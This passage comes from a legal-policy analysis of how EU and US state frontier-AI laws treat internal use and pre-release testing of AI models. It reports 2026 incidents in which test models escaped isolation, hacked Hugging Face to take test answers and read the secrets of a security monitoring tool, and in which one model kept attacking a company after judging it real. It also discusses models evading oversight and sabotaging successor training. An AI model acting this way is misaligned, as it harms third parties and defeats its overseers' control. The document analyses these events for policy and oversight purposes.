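The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's model duties into more detailed measures. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that several AI developers have signed it, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Slaughter and May point out that, by the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive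 evidence of compliance, so signatories could still face enforcement.

For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith.

Pistillo and Kwon and Casper identify the parts of the Code's safety chapter that matter most for internal use:

| Part of the Code | What a signatory undertakes |
|---|---|
| Measure 1.2 | Assess systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, with new evaluations after set changes in compute or in the tools and access the model has |
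| Measure 4.2 | Continue to develop, market or use the model only if its systemic risks are acceptable |
| Measure 7.1 | Report how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| Measure 7.3 | Outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI |
| Commitment 9 | Report serious incidents throughout the lifecycle |
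| Appendix 1.3 | Treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk |

Measure 4.2 is the strongest of these. The Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable must stop using it internally and may have to stop training it. But Measure 4.1 lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. Kwon and Casper worry that developers will describe internal use as a lower-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

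The reporting measures are weaker because the detailed Model Report, which contains the information on internal use, is due only when a signatory places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that, before then, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety processes, along with any incident reports. The AI Office might therefore not learn that a model helped build its successor until after the work was finished. The Code also applies only to models that the Act covers, so signing it does not settle any of the arguments about recital 97.

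### Cases A, C and D

In the table, "settled" means that the text and the Commission's stated position give a clear answer, although a court could still disagree.

| Case | Situation | Does the Act cover the model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff use an unreleased model to build its successor | Same pre-training run as a model already sold in the EU | Yes, subject to any transition period | Settled |
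| A | New run, EU launch planned | Notification is due during training | Settled |
| A | New run, EU launch planned | Other systemic-risk duties before launch | Contested |
| A | New run, used by EU staff, no launch planned | Depends on recital 97 | Contested |
| A | New run, used only in the US, no launch planned | Probably not | Largely settled |
| C: only vetted partners have access | At least one commercial partner uses it in the EU | Yes | Settled |
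| C | All partners use it outside the EU | Not yet on the market, but notification is due if an EU launch is planned | Settled |
| D: the developer sells nothing | No staff, users or launch plans in the EU | No | Settled |
| D | Staff in the EU use the model | Depends on recital 97 | Contested |

In case A, an older model helps build its successor, and the two may have different legal positions. If the developer plans to sell only the successor in Europe, it must notify the Commission about the successor but can still argue that the older model was never on the Union market.

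In case C, supplying the model to a single customer, even for free, places it on the Union market if the supply is commercial and the customer can use the model in the Union. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Anthropic first shared Mythos with companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and by June also with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had spent weeks asking for access. The supply to ENISA probably placed the model on the Union market, unless Anthropic could show that it was a security collaboration and not a commercial activity. For the American companies, the answer depends on whether their European staff could use the model. Restricted access is therefore much easier to bring under the EU rules than purely internal use. CEPS makes a good case that the legal text is mostly sufficient for restricted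 access and that enforcement is the weaker part, and it criticises the AI Office for relying on developers' own reports.

Case D shows that EU duties depend heavily on having customers. A company that never places a model on the market is not a provider, so it has nothing to notify. The Commission's power to designate a model does not obviously change this, because the resulting duties also fall on providers. If such a company opened a research office in Paris, Pistillo's integration argument could apply, but so could the internal-process exception in its strongest form, because a company with no products or services has nothing for the model to be essential to. Coverage would then depend on whether the model affected people's rights, or on whether a court read "always" in recital 97 literally.

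## The EU research exemption and the 2026 testing incidents

Even if internal use brings a model within Article 2(1) and recital 97, its developer can rely on the AI Act's exclusions for research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The main dispute about how the Act applies before release is now whether the exclusions cover those tests.

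### The three exclusions

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models, along with their output, that a developer has "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose".
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies to this work, and the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.
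- Article 3(63) is the carve-out in the definition of a general-purpose model, for research, development and prototyping before market placement.

Article 2(6) has no time limit, so a model that qualifies stays outside the Act for as long as scientists use it. The Article 2(8) exemption ends at deployment. Pistillo points out that Article 2(8) concerns work done on a model, whereas Article 2(6) concerns work done with one. Training and testing a coding agent can fall under Article 2(8), but later using the agent to write code for staff cannot.

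The exception for real-world testing is narrower than it sounds. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital testing a diagnostic tool on patients would be a typical example. The definition describes planned trials of AI systems and does not mention models.

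Article 3(63) exempts models used for research before release, but recital 97 describes the exemption as covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of research. Read literally, the article would exempt a model that runs experiments in the morning and fixes the company's payment software in the afternoon, while the recital would not. The recital's version makes more sense, because developers use almost every unreleased model for some research, so a literal reading of the article would leave few models subject to the duty to notify the Commission during training. But a recital cannot override an article, so a developer could reasonably argue for the literal reading.

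### Scientific and commercial research

Pistillo reads the words "specifically" and "sole" in Article 2(6) as limiting the exemption to models built and used only for scientific research, which would exclude nearly every general-purpose model a company intends to sell. He also relies on recital 25, which keeps any other system used for research within the Act. The same recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes into service.

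The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research can go up to full-scale production. He takes two tests from this, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI:

| Work | Pistillo's tentative classification |
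|---|---|
| Training a deliberately flawed model to study deception | Scientific |
| Training a small model to study how its internal computations work | Scientific |
| Improving a training method to fix weaknesses in current products | Product-oriented |
| Making better use of AI chips | Product-oriented |

On this reading, a commercial company can do exempt research. For example, OpenAI trained models similar to the long-outdated GPT-2, with most of their internal connections set to zero to make their workings easier to follow. Pistillo counts this work as scientific. A model that OpenAI built to automate the training of its next product would not qualify, even if scientists used it.

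The broad reading relies on the EU's data protection regulation, which Pistillo also discusses. Under its preamble, scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. A developer could argue that a model built only to speed up AI research fits that description, whatever the company sells afterwards. Pistillo concedes that his own tests have weaknesses. Scale is a poor guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a company might adopt a learning method from basic research as the design of its next product.

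His reading still fits the text better. If all commercial research counted as scientific, there would be no reason for recital 25 to treat product-oriented research separately. The word "sole" applies under both readings, so a model that also writes production code would lose the exemption.

A gap remains even on the narrow reading. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks the "or" might exempt a research-only system built around a general-purpose model. A developer could then put its newest model into a research-only agent and claim that the agent was exempt. Under the product-oriented test, an agent that improved the company's products would not be exempt, but someone would first have to establish what the agent was working on.

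### Testing on real work

Article 2(8) stops applying once a developer puts an AI system into service for its intended purpose. An agent built to write code fulfills that purpose when it writes code that the company keeps. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption therefore ends when ordinary internal use begins, even if evaluations remain. A developer that is still evaluating a model would lose the exemption, for example, if its engineers let the model write code that goes to customers.

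The developer can reply that people test tools by trying them on real work, and that a trial with ten engineers is still development. The Act gives no rule for separating development from use. A sensible rule would count work as use if the company would have wanted it done even if it learned nothing about the model. By that standard, the software migrations that Anthropic described as "prerelease testing" of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 look like use. But counting them as use only ends the exemption. The developer would have duties for the model itself only if the use also met the conditions in recital 97 and took place in the Union.

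The Article 2(8) exclusion applies to each model separately, so a provider that sells older models can still rely on it for a new one. But an upgraded version from the same pre-training run does not count as a new model, so if the original is already on sale in the EU, testing the upgrade does not count as testing before market placement.

Once a model is on the market, its provider has a duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Code of Practice extends that duty to the model's earlier development. The Code is voluntary and cannot remove an exclusion in the Act, but it supports a middle position in which a developer may test freely and, once the model is on the market, the Commission may ask how the developer managed the risks of that testing.

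### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in mid-July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, and Hugging Face did not know which model it ran on.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that it had been measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with their usual refusals deliberately reduced. The models got out of an isolated test environment and took the answers to their test from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that they were pursuing only this narrow goal.

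OpenAI's August technical report shows how far the agents got. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and fully controlled at least one machine. They obtained passwords or similar credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. They also got into accounts on four other online services and used two of these to relay or store data.

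OpenAI's disclosure describes stolen data and unauthorised access, but no deleted data or interrupted services. Hugging Face still had to contain an attack and reconstruct what happened, and the episode affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

It is not entirely clear which company noticed first. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its side and begun containment when the two companies made contact. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack itself, the public might have learned of the breach later or not at all.

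On 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. It has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype. OpenAI's August report lists further measures, including tighter network controls on its research systems and monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to assess the models' behaviour.

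### The three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes the results. The company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real organisations' systems. The tests were exercises in breaking into fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments.

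Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident. Harmful software that it had put online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Its early reasoning included the possibility that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then wrongly concluded that everything was a simulation.

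In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern because the newest of the three models behaved best, but it cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also temporarily halted training.

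Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasts them with OpenAI's case, in which the models broke through the isolation themselves. This difference matters for judging the models but matters less for a regulator, who would ask in both cases why the developer's precautions had failed. Anthropic's case is more worrying in terms of detection, because nobody noticed for up to three months. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed hacking of real systems during pre-deployment tests.

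### The Commission's powers and inquiries

When these incidents became public, the Commission could not yet investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Tech Policy Press explains. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model directly and restrict or withdraw it from the market. Since 10 August, an implementing regulation (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) has set out how a provider must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond before the Commission fines it.

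The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including those with no revenue.

The Commission had signalled that such incidents were within its remit. Fortune (2026) quotes a statement from the end of July that lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks the rules cover.

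In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews reported the same day, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

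The European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves. The experts worried that many incidents may go unreported, according to the Euronews article cited in Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's case gives some reason for that concern, since neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

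Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December it had not opened them. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

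Because the incidents took place before 2 August, a company could object to a fine on the grounds that the Commission had no power to impose one at the time. The Commission would have a firmer basis for fining failures that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that the company never corrected. The Act also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

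### The dispute over escaped models

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. An anonymous Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

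Others argue from the purpose of the law. MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, as saying the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told MLex that the danger begins with "technological availability", not public release. His remark is a good reason to change the law, but it does not establish that the current text covers testing.

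The official's argument has little support in the text. An escape doesn't fit the definition of real-world testing, because nobody planned a trial outside the laboratory. "Putting into service" and "placing on the market" both require someone to supply a system or model, which a developer doesn't do when its agent escapes. Article 2(1) contains no general rule that an effect on the EU market is enough for the Act to apply. The chemicals regulation lends some support, since it favours scientific research only when it is done under controlled conditions, and a test that reaches strangers' computers is not controlled. But Pistillo uses that comparison to interpret Article 2(6), whereas the dispute here is about Article 2(8), which does not mention control.

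The Commission has a better argument that does not depend on the escape. Article 2(8) covers only testing before market placement, so it does not apply if a model was already on the Union market when its developer tested it. Several of the models had been released, although much of the public debate treats them all as unreleased. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, and Axios describes activity by the agents in OpenAI's systems as late as 19 July. Anthropic sells Opus 4.7 and has supplied Mythos 5 to vetted partners since 9 June. The developer could reply that it had never marketed a version with reduced safeguards, but under the Commission's guidelines, that version is the same model.

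Once a model was on sale, the Commission could apply the duty to manage risk throughout its lifecycle even to a test that took place before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described such a theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

### Case B

In case B, a model harms another organisation during testing, before its release. The exclusions give different results when applied to the models in the summer's incidents. The table assumes that a model on sale was available in the EU and is too new to benefit from the transition period.

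| Model | Status | Does Article 2(8) exclude the test? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public from 9 July | No, for any testing after release |
| OpenAI's prototype | Never intended for release | Probably, unless it came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Released in 2026 | Only if the test came before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted partners from 9 June | Only if the test came before partners in the EU had access |
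| Anthropic's research model | Unreleased | Probably, with the same caveat as for OpenAI's prototype |

Where the research exemption does not apply, the company is subject to the Act, but the Commission must still show that it breached a duty. An escape alone does not prove this, because the Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks, not eliminate them. OpenAI's position is harder to defend if the company saw warning signs weeks before the incident, as Axios reports. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking for internet access beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

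OpenAI's prototype is the hardest model to bring under the Act, even though OpenAI describes it as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If it came from a new pre-training run, no version of it was ever on the market, and OpenAI says it planned no release. Article 3(63) would then also exclude it from the definition of a general-purpose model, and the Commission's only remaining argument would be the virus comparison. The Commission could still ask about the prototype while investigating the marketed model, since both were involved in the same breach. A developer that sold no models in Europe would not face even that inquiry under the AI Act, although its victims could still rely on general law.

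## Internal use under the laws of California, New York and Illinois

A company comes under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) by training a frontier model. The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. It has no exemption for research and does not mention a market, so the arguments that decide most of the European cases do not arise.

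Because intention is enough, a developer is covered from the first day of training. Suppose a developer plans a run of 4 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. It is a frontier developer from day 1, although the model reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations only on day 25. But a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A copy that staff tried out on day 20 would not literally be a frontier model, so duties concerning frontier models might not apply to it. This probably matters little in practice, since early copies are less useful.

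Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
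- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition clearly includes models that were never released outside the company. But the harm has to be very large, and that requirement limits the Act more than whether a model has been released.

### Duties by trigger

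The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Trigger | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Being a large frontier developer | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers |
| Deciding to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally" | Review the risk assessments and safeguards, as the framework describes | Large developers |
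| Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Discovering a critical safety incident | Report it to the state within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers |

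Three of the ten topics the framework must address directly concern unreleased models: how the developer protects their weights, how it reviews a model before extensive internal use, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

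SB 53 only indirectly requires a company to review a model before its engineers start using it. The company must describe in its framework how it approaches such reviews, and then do what it described. A commitment to review a model before more than 50 employees get access creates a clear obligation, but a commitment to consider risks "where appropriate" would be difficult to break.

The transparency report is the only one of these duties that depends on deployment. A company does not have to publish one for a model if it never gives a third party access to that model. Smaller developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also report the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

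Summaries of internal-use risk go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), late amendments removed the risk assessments for internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The legislature's stated reason was that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety. The exemption from public records covers the whole summary, including harmless parts as well as details that would be unwise to publish, such as how a model evades a company's monitoring.

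### Undefined words and lawful omissions

SB 53 does not define "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees with access, the computing power they use, or how much the model does without supervision. Each developer can choose which meaning to apply, so two companies could use equally capable models in the same way and only one would have to review the risks first.

"Assessment" is also undefined. A developer has to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so on a literal reading it has nothing to send if it made no assessment that quarter. The framework partly closes this gap, because a developer that has promised regular assessments must carry them out, but it is free to promise only one a year.

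The third undefined term is "internal use". The Act refers to the internal use of a developer's "frontier models" without limiting this to unreleased ones, which favours the wider meaning that Charnock and colleagues prefer. The Act is less clear about whether internal use includes testing. A safety evaluation uses a model inside the company, but many engineers would call this testing rather than use.

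A developer could lawfully leave a good deal out of its summaries and published documents:

- the model's name, permissions and tasks, because the Act does not prescribe what a summary contains;
- risks too small to count as catastrophic, such as the theft of another company's customer data;
- details in its published documents that would reveal trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redaction and keeps the original for five years;
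- anything that it could disclose only by breaking a contract with a federal body, since the Act gives way where the two strictly conflict.

The main limit on these omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that described one reassuring test and left out an alarming one could well violate the ban. A developer can defend such a statement by showing that it was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

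The filing schedule can also delay a summary until after a model's release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it. If a company files every 13 weeks, and a six-week period of internal use can begin at any point in that cycle, the chance that a filing date falls within that period is 6/13, or about 46%. The state would therefore receive its next summary after release more often than not. A developer may also propose a longer "reasonable" schedule, which does not require California's agreement.

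### Penalties and missing powers

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.003% of revenue, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit would probably deter it more than the money.

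SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, and a developer does not need the state's approval to train a model or let its staff use it. It also gives no official the power to order a company to stop using a model, even if a confidential summary sent to the Office of Emergency Services describes a serious danger. The Attorney General could, however, sue a developer for breaking a promise in its framework.

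SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate even a substantial catastrophic risk that it has identified, as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argued in November 2025. But companies have slightly less freedom than this suggests, because the framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards in response to its assessments, and the developer must then apply them. To drop such a commitment, a developer would have to change its framework and publicly justify the change.

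### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced its text, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one core template, and their definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are almost identically worded. The differences below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

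| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force since 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule that the state accepts | Every three months, or a schedule that the state accepts |
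| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a model; renewed every two years | Same trigger; renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Anthropic had identified its three testing incidents by 24 July. If the incidents had met the legal definition and all three laws had been in force, Anthropic would have had to report them to New York and Illinois by 27 July and to California by 8 August. The earliest incidents dated from April, but even the shorter deadline would not have required an earlier report, because the deadlines start only once the developer knows something is wrong.

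Registration is the closest these laws come to imposing a duty before private development begins. From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's offices, main owners and contacts, but need not describe any model. The agencies may ask for more information, but the laws do not require them to assess a model's safety before accepting a statement. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

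New York's Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Internal use meets this test more easily than the EU's requirement of supply in the Union, because a model can operate without a supplier or customer. If a Californian company's engineers in Manhattan use its unreleased coding agent, the model is very probably operating in New York. A developer with no staff, computers or customers in the state could fall outside the Act.

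The Department of Financial Services, which will house the office that administers the RAISE Act, can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might define "extensively" or specify what a summary must contain without new legislation. It may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow their agencies to share incident reports but have no similar provision for these summaries.

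Illinois also requires an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. Because the audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the framework and the internal-use summaries, an auditor could discover that a company had promised to assess an internal model and never did so. The auditor would not have to say whether the promise was good enough. The state receives the audit report with redactions.

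The audit provision is another place where the drafters reverted to thinking about released products. A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed", plus five years. If a company uses its models only internally, it is unclear when those five years would start.

### The first year of SB 53

The California Office of Emergency Services' page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where the public can also report incidents. The public cannot tell from the page how many companies have filed or what they wrote. The office must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 1 January 2027. It has no such duty for the internal-use summaries, so even their number may stay private.

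The best-documented event of the year is an incident that the law did not cover. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute has four categories of critical safety incident, and the facts that OpenAI disclosed fit them badly:

| Category | The Hugging Face breach |
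|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights that causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but with no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

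The last category is the only one that does not require actual harm. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and read secrets belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. The Act excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. A regulator would still need evidence that the models used deception rather than exploited a technical weakness, and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state's conclusion is defensible on this wording. It also means an AI system can run code on another company's servers without its developer having to report it to California.

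Part of the reason is the late amendments, which the Assembly committee describes as narrowing some incident categories to cases of actual harm. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in 2024 by vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

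The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists minimum standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and development, wider incident reporting, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. All of these measures need new legislation.

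### Disclosure and its limits

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A legislature that set a testing standard in 2025 would have designed it for that year's models. Under a disclosure law, each company can update its tests, and the state can hold the company to its promises.

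*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence for officials to check. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California will need better evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, which gives them practical knowledge of the law and an interest in its outcome.

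Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but objects that it has no verification, minimum standards, means of updating or emergency powers. The group was arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law, and its point about updating is weaker in California, whose legislature can amend a statute much faster than Congress. Illinois has since partly answered the complaint about verification with its audits, and New York the one about updating with its rule-making power. But New York's amended RAISE Act drops two standards the group had praised, which required reasonable safeguards and forbade the release of models with unreasonable risks.

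The evidence argument is stronger for released models than for internal ones. Outsiders can compare a published system card with their own tests and with what other companies report. They cannot do this with a confidential summary, so its value depends almost entirely on whether a few officials have the time and knowledge to question it. The summer's incidents are another reason not to rely on the current reporting rules, since the public learned of them only because the companies chose to publish.

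Disclosure is still useful. Without published frameworks, the Attorney General would have no promises to enforce under SB 53, and a stricter regulator would need the same information before setting a standard. The critics' best argument is that California has already learned enough to go beyond disclosure, and Newsom's recommendations suggest that his administration agrees.

### The four cases

When staff use an unreleased model to build its successor (case A), a large developer must already have a framework that covers this use, and must include any assessment of the risk in its next summary to the state. The definition of catastrophic risk covers use of "a frontier model" that contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model". These need not be the same model, so the definition can include harm that appears only later. If the older model secretly sabotaged the newer one's training,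 and the newer one later escaped control, the risk would have come from the older model's internal use. Faster research or a growing lead over competitors would not by itself count as a catastrophic risk. The developer may continue the work whatever its assessment finds, unless its framework commits it to stop.

SB 53 covers the risk in Case B, in which a model breaks into another organisation's computers during a test, because testing is part of "development". The European arguments about where research ends are not needed here. The company still owes no incident report unless the event fits one of the four categories, and the breach of Hugging Face did not. The Attorney General may have a stronger case under the company's framework. If OpenAI or Anthropic had promised to isolate such tests, or to check for internet access before they began, and then failed to do so, that failure could be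 a violation even though nobody was hurt. The outcome of a suit would depend on what each company had written.

The three definitions of "deploy" matter most for restricted access (case C). Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview on their own software, so Anthropic would have to publish a transparency report by the day access began. If OpenAI's partners received GPT-5.6 mainly to evaluate it, the exception for evaluation applied, and no report was due until the public launch. Illinois also excludes access for "researching" a model, which could cover a university that studies how the model behaves but not a bank that uses it to inspect the bank's own code. A model that only outside evaluators use may count as neither deployed nor in internal use. The framework would then apply, but the transparency report and the internal-use summaries might not be required.

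Case D, the developer that sells nothing, has the fewest duties. If Safe Superintelligence counts as a frontier developer, it must report critical safety incidents in California. It likely has no revenue, which would exempt it from the internal-use summaries, the framework, and registration in New York and Illinois, unless a company under common control with it earns enough. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers. Such a company would therefore have a legal duty to report a catastrophe caused by its model, but the frontier laws set no fine for failing to report it.

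## Federal policy in the United States

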